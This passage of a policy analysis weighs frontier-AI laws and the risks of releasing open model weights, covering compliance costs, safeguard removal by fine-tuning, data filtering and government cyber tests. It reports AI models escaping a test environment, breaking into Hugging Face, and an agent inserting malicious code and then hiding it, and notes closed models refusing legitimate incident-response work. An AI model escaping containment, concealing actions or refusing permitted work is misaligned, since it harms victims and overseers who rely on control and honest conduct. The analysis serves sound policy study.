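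Some effects of the GDPR lasted. Compared with American companies, European ones stored 26 per cent less data on Microsoft's cloud service in the law's second year, a larger gap than in its first. One aim of the GDPR was to reduce the use of personal data, so this is also evidence that the law worked.

Franke, Brantly and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance*, surveyed 56 open-source programmers about the GDPR and analysed 31,462 proposed code changes, half of them related to the law. The GDPR-related changes involved significantly more coding and reviewing than the others. The programmers mostly disliked the law and rarely consulted lawyers, often relying on improvised checks. Three-quarters of the respondents came through Twitter and Reddit, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. The study shows that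 compliance is laborious, but it does not show that open-source projects lost ground to companies.

### Two disputes over published code

The GDPR doesn't regulate the publication of software. Two other disputes came closer to the question of open weights.

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The NSA, which advised on these licences, had an interest in foreigners using encryption it could break. Officials treated posting code on the internet as export. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so his supporters published the program's source code as a book that people overseas could scan.

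The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the US government for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the licensing system violated free speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Since then, people have been able to publish encryption source code without a licence, though at first they had to send the authorities a link or a copy.

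In practice, the dispute over encryption exports replaced the need for government permission with a duty to notify. It didn't establish a constitutional right to publish model weights, which people can't read the way they read source code. It does support the fear that security agencies will try to control a technology for their own reasons. It offers little support for the fear that regulation favours large companies, because Microsoft and Netscape also opposed the controls, which forced them to sell weaker products abroad. The government also misjudged the balance of risks, but that lesson might not apply to AI, since encryption mainly protects the people who use it. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak encryption made for export.

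The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, sets security requirements for products that contain software. The draft exempted open-source software only if it was developed outside a commercial activity. Open-source foundations protested that it was unclear what counted as commercial, and that a non-profit might have to certify code it gave away just because companies used that code in their products.

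The final Act, adopted in 2024, created the category of open-source software steward for organisations, such as foundations, that support a project without selling it as a product. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but regulators can't fine them. A company that puts the code in a commercial product has the full duties of a manufacturer, including checking the open-source parts it uses. The main duties begin in December 2027, so nobody can yet measure the effect on open-source projects.

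The Act established that the EU could regulate commercial software without treating everyone who publishes code as a manufacturer. A similar non-manufacturer category might suit a non-profit that maintains or hosts other people's AI models. It suits the developer of a frontier model less well, because the developer decided how to train the model, and a hospital that downloads it can't easily find out whether it has dangerous abilities. A company that builds a product from open-source code, by contrast, can inspect and repair that code.

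### What frontier rules cost

The Commission's impact assessment, published with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, estimated that meeting the requirements for a high-risk AI system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. A supporting study put the cost of setting up a quality-management system at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that didn't already have one. At the higher figure, setting one up would cost a company with one such AI system nearly twice what the AI system is worth, while a company with 50 would pay €6,600 for each.

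The assessment's total for the whole economy doesn't show this difference. According to Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), a consultancy paper, the assessment calculated the cost of meeting the requirements as a fixed proportion of the AI market's value. That method can't show whether small companies pay proportionally more, because it applies the same proportion regardless of company size. The assessment also doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

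The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) looked at those models directly and compared the cost of compliance with the total investment in each. Total investment is a fairer basis than the cost of the final training run alone because it can include salaries and infrastructure. But the study analysed Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, and the final Act has different duties and thresholds.

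Official analyses of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are less helpful because they are not meant to estimate developers' costs. Fiscal analyses for California's legislators deal mainly with what a bill would cost the state, such as staff to handle incident reports. New York's bill memos also have a section on costs to the government.

Researchers at the AI company Martian propose in *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) that every frontier developer be required to publish a small open model that resembles its large one. Their itemised estimate for this proposed duty is $92,759 for each frontier model, or about 0.1 per cent of its training budget, and 0.2 per cent if staff costs doubled the total. The percentage would be higher for models with smaller training budgets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which uses data from the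 research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of the training run at $41 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $2.1 million for GPT-3, so $92,759 would be 0.2 per cent of the first and 4.4 per cent of the second.

The price of chip time matters just as much. Upadhyay and colleagues use Amazon's list price of about $12 per chip-hour. At the $2 assumed earlier, their small model would cost less than $17,000. Using list prices for compliance and discounted prices for training makes the rule look several times more expensive than it is.

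### Fixed and per-model costs

The duties in frontier laws create several kinds of cost, and they grow in different ways.

| Cost | When a developer pays it | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and compliance staff | Every year | The size of the company, but only slightly |
| Independent audit, where the law requires one | Every year | The number and vagueness of the commitments to check |
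| Capability tests and a published report | For each new model | The number of models and the range of risks |
| Incident reports | After each incident | How widely people use the model |
| Waiting for a review | Before each release | The developer's spending while it waits |

The cost of an audit depends on its method. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that a reviewer can save money by grading a company directly against the promises in its safety framework. These promises are often vague, though, so two reviewers might reach different verdicts. Turning the promises into specific controls before the review costs more but makes them easier to follow. A large company can more easily afford this, and could also more easily afford to dispute a reviewer's strict interpretation of a vague promise.

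Suppose $4 million of the $5 million compliance cost in the earlier example is fixed and the other $1 million pays for testing each model. A developer that trains one model a year just above 10^25 FLOP still adds 36 per cent to its training costs. A developer that trains four such models pays $8 million in compliance costs on $56 million of chip time, or 14 per cent. For four models at 10^26 FLOP, the figure is 1.4 per cent. A fixed cost therefore adds the largest percentage to training costs for developers that release few models and train them just above the threshold.

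Real compliance costs are probably less fixed than that. Surveys cited in Johnson's review found that 74 per cent of small and medium-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000 on the GDPR, while the Fortune 500 companies were expected to spend $7.8 billion, or an average of $15.6 million each. If the smaller organisation has $20 million in revenue, $100,000 is 0.5 per cent of it. If the larger one has $20 billion, $15.6 million is 0.08 per cent. The smaller organisation's burden is then about six times as heavy relative to revenue, whereas a completely fixed cost would make it a thousand times as heavy. These figures are rough, and they come from a privacy software company and an association of privacy professionals, which both benefit if companies think compliance takes a lot of work.

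An estimate should also leave out the cost of work that developers would have done anyway. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), promised to publish safety frameworks and test their frontier models. For a company that has kept this promise, a law like SB 53 adds little except deadlines, forms and the risk of a fine. A newcomer has to build the whole system, although some of it might be worth having even without the law.

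### How far the GDPR comparison carries

The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including dentists, and even a student who builds an app has to think about it. Frontier laws apply to very few organisations, and they don't require a student who fine-tunes a model to write a safety framework. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI count that found only 30 models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more by early 2025, many of them from the same companies.

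The GDPR also reduced many companies' income by restricting the data they used for advertising. In the German survey, 38 per cent of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. The fall in new apps therefore cannot be used to measure the effect of paperwork on small developers. A frontier law would reduce income comparably only if it stopped a developer from releasing its models in the way that earns it money, as a strict standard for open weights could.

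But developers below the legal thresholds can still face costs. The websites that dropped small suppliers did so by choice, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that businesses may prefer large suppliers partly because they seem better at complying. A bank that must document its AI systems might similarly prefer a closed provider that offers a contract and test results to an open model that comes with neither. Franke and colleagues note that open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but users may still ask the programmers for help with compliance.

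An exemption can make this worse. Suppose a developer could write full documentation for $200,000, but the law exempts it because its model is open. If 100 companies use the model in regulated products and each spends $20,000 finding out what the documentation would have told them, the exemption saves the developer $200,000 but costs the users $2 million. The users could reduce that cost by sharing their results, and some open developers publish good documentation without being required to. Still, there is some merit in Teichmann's (2026) view that whoever designs and trains a foundation model should bear the transparency and safety duties at that stage.

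Insurers could pass costs on in a similar way if they asked every AI developer for the tests that the law requires only of the largest. Small developers would then have to pay for the tests or go without cover. The law would also apply to smaller developers if its thresholds were lowered, or if training became cheap enough for them to reach the present ones. An estimate that counted only the companies the law now covers would leave out all of these effects.

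### The missing estimate for open-weight developers

None of these estimates gives a reliable figure for open-weight developers. Their costs could be higher than those of closed developers because of extra tests on fine-tuned copies, or lower because of lighter monitoring and the EU's exemption.

A useful study would start with developers' own records of how many staff hours each duty took, what they paid outside testers and lawyers, and how long they had to delay each release. It would cover open and closed developers on both sides of a threshold, and subtract work they already did before the law applied. For open models, it would record the cost of testing fine-tuned copies separately, because a standard written for closed models is most likely to cost more there.

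The researchers would also need to know whether the law changed what developers released. They could compare the share of models released with open weights before and after the law took effect, both above and below its threshold. If, for example, that share fell from 40 to 25 per cent above the threshold and from 60 to 55 per cent below it, the law's estimated effect would be a fall of 10 percentage points. The one-year gap between the start of California's and New York's laws helps with this comparison.

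Only a few dozen models are above the thresholds, so one company's change of strategy could produce the whole result. Developers might also keep a model just below a threshold to avoid the duties, so the researchers would have to check whether an unusual number of models fall there. Interviews could help separate legal costs from commercial reasons for closing a model, though a company that wants to start charging for access may blame the law. The cost records would be more reliable, and regulators could collect them cheaply by adding a question about staff hours to the reports developers already file.

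## What tests and incidents show about the risk of releasing weights

The case for a rule that burdens open developers depends largely on how much danger releasing a model's weights adds. If it would add almost none, the rule would mainly protect incumbents, even if nobody intended that. The evidence comes from tests by developers and governments, and from incidents that someone chose to disclose.

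### How to judge marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging how much risk open models add:

1. Name the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how serious the threat already is without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse.
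5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for hackers using open models to find software flaws, because hackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools first, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had used open models this way. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, a threat that already had victims. People had made such images in Photoshop for years, but open image models require less skill, users can adapt them to depict a particular person, and many run on a phone.

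Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They note that the incomplete studies don't prove an added risk, but aren't necessarily wrong. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

How much risk a release adds depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. A capable open model may add a lot to what a search engine offers, less to what a closed model offers someone who gets past its safeguards, and very little to what last month's open model offers. The last comparison makes a developer's release look least risky, but small increases can add up. Suppose an amateur has a 1 per cent chance of completing some harmful project, and each new open model raises that chance by a tenth. The first model raises it to only 1.1 per cent, but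 after 25 models it is nearly 11 per cent, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it does not treat help from other AI models as already available. But regulators need to know both a model's absolute danger, to decide when to worry, and its marginal risk, to decide whether stopping its release would help. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh the risks of release against the benefits.

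### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before the release, the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

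*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of a skilled group of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on chip time but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, after which it complied with nearly every harmful request and kept its general abilities. People can typically remove the built-in safeguards from released weights cheaply. The researchers then trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in each field.

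The training improved the model's performance in biology, but the modified model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 on three of four internal tests and beat it by one point on the fourth. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above a DeepSeek model with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

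In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. The model failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Needing that many attempts would be a serious handicap for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, and the company released it.

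This design is much better than the usual test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because it examines the version an attacker would use. But the researchers did not give rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. Other weaknesses could make it look too safe. The training sets were small, the software tools were simple, most of the biology questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, and OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. Attackers can also keep improving a published model for years with methods that did not exist when OpenAI tested it.

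A law requiring this kind of test could favour large companies, because the cost would burden small developers most and few of them have a team that could do the test well. A government laboratory could run the tests instead, which would also mean that developers no longer judged their own models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out of the model.

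O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on the full data and others on data filtered using a list of keywords to find documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document the list flagged, which was 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. The other filter used a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents in part of the data before removing any of them.

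The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. By the formula used earlier, processing that much text would cost an attacker only about $17 in chip time for a model of this size. So the protection comes from the difficulty of collecting the text, which would be easier for a well-informed attacker than for an amateur.

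Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. Their models were small, answered single questions, and took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/4,000 of the American legal threshold.

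OpenAI had also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data, roughly halving several sources, and saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores. The remaining material may have been enough for the model to learn the subject.

The findings on filtering are encouraging for small developers. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, so the amount required mostly grows with the size of the model instead of being the same for everyone. The researchers also published their code, which spares a small developer much of the work of building a filter.

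Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative developed by AE Studio and Anthropic. The developer adds a small module for each sensitive subject and directs most of what the model learns about that subject into it. The developer can then switch off the virology module for most users and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. One training run produces all the versions, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each.

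The researchers measured what a model had forgotten by how much ordinary training would give the same score. In a trial with children's stories, the modular model did as well on the topics it was meant to keep as an ordinary model after 95 per cent of its training. On one topic it was meant to forget, the figure was 61 per cent, close to the 65 per cent for filtering. The researchers then tested virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The method closely matched filtering, and the difference between a model after removal and one trained on everything was clearer in larger models.

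But Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, 600 times fewer than in the *Deep Ignorance* study. They say this represents a limited attacker, and that a better-equipped one should recover some of the lost ability. Their cybersecurity material was research papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing a module would stop a model from breaking into a network. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which developers want to keep.

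A developer could build a model in modules, publish it without the sensitive ones, and sell the complete version to vetted customers. That would make open release safer, but it would also reserve some of the most valuable abilities for the company and those customers. Defenders who rely on open models for security work would lose the module they need most.

### Government tests of Chinese models

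CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted by a third party. That model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

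These figures are weak evidence about the risk of open weights. An agent that outsiders can hijack is mainly a danger to whoever uses it, so the first result is a good reason for a bank to choose another model. The refusal rate is also of limited relevance, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. The study didn't compare open models with closed ones, since one of the four American models was gpt-oss, which is open-weight.

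CAISI's later tests measure what the models can do, which matters more once people can modify them. In December 2025 CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, although CAISI works for a government that wants American models to lead.

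CAISI assessed Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covered the next version. The table shows how open models did in these cyber tests.

| Open-weight model | Cyber test | Result | Closed models for comparison |
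|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Exploiting flaws in web applications | 51% | GPT-5: 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 285 difficult hacking puzzles | 32%, estimated from a sample | GPT-5.5: 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 on average | Best American models: step 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | The same network | Step 17 on average | Best American models: step 28.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new networks with stronger defences | About the same as Claude Mythos 5 | Neither model completed AISI's hardest network |

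Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On another test, of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The security company Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set.

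The simulated network in the K3 assessment had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also built in a route to the target and gave the model initial access. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts would probably give a real security team several chances to notice it. However, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined user might do better.

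The comparison also understates how useful open models are to criminals. For the K3 assessment, the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. So a criminal who can't get past Anthropic's or OpenAI's protections might be better off with the weaker open model.

Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 and that the model refused none of AISI's cyber tasks. A cost that low is unlikely to deter anyone. Mythos 5 came out in June and the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, so similar ability became available to anyone after about five months.

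### The Hugging Face and Kimi K3 incidents

In the best-known incident of 2026, closed models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. Fortune (2026) notes that other OpenAI models may have taken part. According to The Record, the models reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it hosts for the public.

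After a security incident, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Anthropic's models refused much of the work, so the company turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards on closed models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Running the open model on its own machines, the company did in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside its systems.

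Brookings uses the case to argue that guardrails on closed models can create security problems. That seems right, but a closed provider could partly solve this by approving security teams in advance and giving them a version that refuses less. Even then, Hugging Face would have had to send its logs to another company during the attack. An open model also works for victims that no provider has approved.

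The case also shows that keeping weights private does not guarantee control. But OpenAI had the only copies, so it could stop the test and change how it ran the next one. If a stranger had downloaded the models and run them carelessly, Hugging Face might never have learned where the attack came from.

In August, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported, citing the American cybersecurity company Frontier Security, that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government cyber-testing environment. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made similar escapes. MacCarthy also cites a case reported by AISI, in which an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and then to hide what it had done.

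Open and closed models have both escaped, and these cases are too few to show which escape more often. Releasing weights matters more for what the developer can fix afterwards. Moonshot can train the next version to behave better, but it can't correct the copies of K3 that people already have.

### Misuse that people have documented

Fake sexual images are still the clearest case of widespread harm from open models. In cybersecurity, there are individual cases involving both open and closed models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software, probably Russian, that used an open-weight model from Alibaba to write its commands. Four months later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations, a few of which succeeded. Wallace and colleagues also cite OpenAI's reports of hackers who used its models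 to write phishing messages.

The better-known attacks involve closed models, partly because closed providers can see what their customers do. If criminals misused a closed model and an open one 100 times each, the closed provider might notice 50 of the cases on its service, while investigators might trace only two cases to the open model. The public record would then contain 50 closed-model cases and two open-model cases. The Ukrainian case was unusually visible because the software reached the model through an online service instead of running it privately.

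Disclosure also depends on companies' incentives. A closed provider that reports misuse shows that its monitoring works, but it may prefer not to disclose an embarrassing failure. Victims often don't know whether an attacker used AI. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

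### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders in cybersecurity

Defenders in cybersecurity have a great advantage because once someone finds and repairs a flaw in a widely used program, everyone can install the repair at almost no cost. Open models let small security teams help find and repair flaws without a contract or anyone's approval. AISI also uses open weights for some of its safety research.

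Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate of the cyber risk on three openly stated assumptions: that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, that defenders would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance. The first still holds for organisations with access to the best closed models, which are several months ahead of open ones. The second is doubtful for a small hospital with old software and no security staff. The third has looked weaker since spring 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. The researchers also said they knew of no criminal use of open models to find software flaws, but they wrote that in early 2024, when the models were far less capable.

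AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. That suggests a fairly modest rule of delaying a new open model's release by a few months if a test finds it much better at attacking networks than any model people can already download. Defenders could use closed models to find and repair flaws before the release. A permanent ban would add little protection if a foreign developer published something similar within the year, and defenders would lose a useful tool. The delay would still cost an open developer money, while a closed developer could keep selling to approved customers.

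### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders in biology

Amodei worries that capable models would help attackers more than defenders in biology, because repairs there are much slower than in software. In the reply Anthropic published in July, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid vaccines into use, as an example of how long defence takes even in the best case. A vaccine also has to be manufactured and given to people one dose at a time, whereas a software repair costs nothing to copy. If Amodei is right about what models will be able to do, attackers would have an advantage even if defenders had the same model.

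Kapoor and colleagues were more sceptical in 2024. They cited two studies in which access to language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker must also do the laboratory work. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who was talking about more capable models. O'Brien and colleagues recount that by mid-2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. OpenAI had begun treating one of its products as "High" in biology as a precaution.

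Those were closed models with safeguards. Given how fast open models have been catching up in other fields, some may well have similar biological abilities by now, but there is little public evidence. CAISI's published scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 don't measure help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. V4 Pro was much closer to GPT-5.5 in general science than in hacking. On one set of difficult science questions, it scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. If dangerous biology is more like answering science questions than like breaking into networks, open models could be closer to the frontier in biology than in hacking.

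MacCarthy describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the refusals were gone, but not whether the instructions would work or would help an amateur more than a textbook would. A proper study would compare groups of novices with and without the model on harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, and would be much slower and more expensive than asking the model questions.

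The lack of biological attacks so far is weak evidence of safety. Even if open models created a 10 per cent chance of a major attack every year, there would be a 73 per cent chance of three years passing without one. The July open letter asked the government to act on demonstrated harms. That standard is reasonable for fake images and much of cybersecurity, where harm is frequent and often repairable, but for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, the government would have to wait until one had happened before acting.

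## Whether compute thresholds reach the right models, and what the market has done

Most frontier laws use training compute to decide which models to examine, on the assumption that the most dangerous models take the most compute to train. If that is wrong, a law could burden developers of fairly harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

### Open models near the thresholds

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and could not rule out another 22. At least four of the 33 now have public weights. Few developers disclose their training compute, so Epoch calculates it where it can from a model's size and training data, or from the chips and training time. Otherwise it infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch checked this method on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B,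 it got 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

Epoch's list stops before the largest recent releases, so their training compute has to be estimated from what the developers have said. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, but Moonshot has not published how many training tokens, chips or chip-hours it used, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. The usual formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as its predecessor was (*Kimi K2*, 2025), and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP if it was trained on 28.5 trillion, the number Z.ai reports for GLM-5.

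Mistral has disclosed more about its hardware. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company trained Mistral Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so at 40 per cent of that speed:

C = 4,000 × (5.3 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

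But the model has only 49 billion active parameters. Using GLM-5's token count, the other formula gives 8.4 × 10^24, so the two methods put the model on opposite sides of the threshold.

| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision: size and training data |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision: chips and training time |
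| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision: partly benchmark scores |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision: size and training data |
| Kimi K3 | 1.0 to 1.8 × 10^25 | Known size, assumed number of tokens |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.8 to 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and time, or known size and assumed tokens |

Amazon's Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). It would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold at about 30 trillion training tokens, slightly more than GLM-5 used, so it too could be above or below the threshold. Later training and private synthetic data would raise all the estimates for recent models.

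None of these models is likely to be above 10^26, where the duties in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act begin. K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. The models that Epoch estimates are above it, such as Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 and Grok 4, were all released as closed models. On current estimates, the American compute threshold covers no well-known open-weight model, so it is hard to argue that these laws already burden open developers.

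That could change by the end of 2028. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by then, and 81 above 10^26. Its high-end figures, each with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded, are 306 and 148. Its growth rates imply about 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026. The forecast counts open and closed models together, and many will come from the same few companies, so it is a poor guide to how many small developers will be affected.

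### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They take an open model's score and count back from its release to when a closed model first scored as well. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 figure was three months. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index in October 2026, was six to seven months behind.

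The measured gap between open models and the frontier depends heavily on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train for a public test, even by accident, because its questions and answers circulate on the web. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025.

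A model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, another combination of benchmarks, while the best closed model scored 60. A month later, Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the index, against 59.9 and 58.9 for the two leading closed models, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

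Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a mid-year company blog post, extended the trend on that index and projected that the gap would reach zero around 3 December. Two days before that date, Amazon (2026) released Ergo with a comparison of 13 open and closed models. The table shows the best score for each kind of model, open and closed, in per cent.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
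|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 77.9 | Claude Fable 5.2: 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 63.3 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 65.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (harder software engineering) | Ergo: 31.5 | Claude Fable 5.2: 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 35.7 | Claude Fable 5.2: 70.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | Ergo: 65.4 | Claude Opus 5.5: 85.3 |
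| Amazon's private very long tasks | Ergo: 20.5 | Claude Fable 5.2: 72.6 |

So the prediction came true on one popular coding test but failed badly elsewhere. Amazon chose the tests and ran many of them itself, but it had no reason to make Ergo look this far behind Claude. The largest gap is on very long tasks, which matter for safety because a serious network attack is also a long task.

Even so, Ergo beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Amazon's private software tasks by 65 per cent to 55. GPT-5.5 came out in late April, so on that test Ergo is probably no more than about seven months behind, even though it trails by 20 points. The lag in months matters most to defenders who want to know how long they have to prepare, while the gap in scores better shows how much a closed developer can offer that an open one can't. All these comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally.

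### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which is above every threshold, though it calls this figure speculative. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below them all. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute, yet the two models have nearly the same score on Epoch's index, 147 and 148. Such a difference in compute can have several causes.

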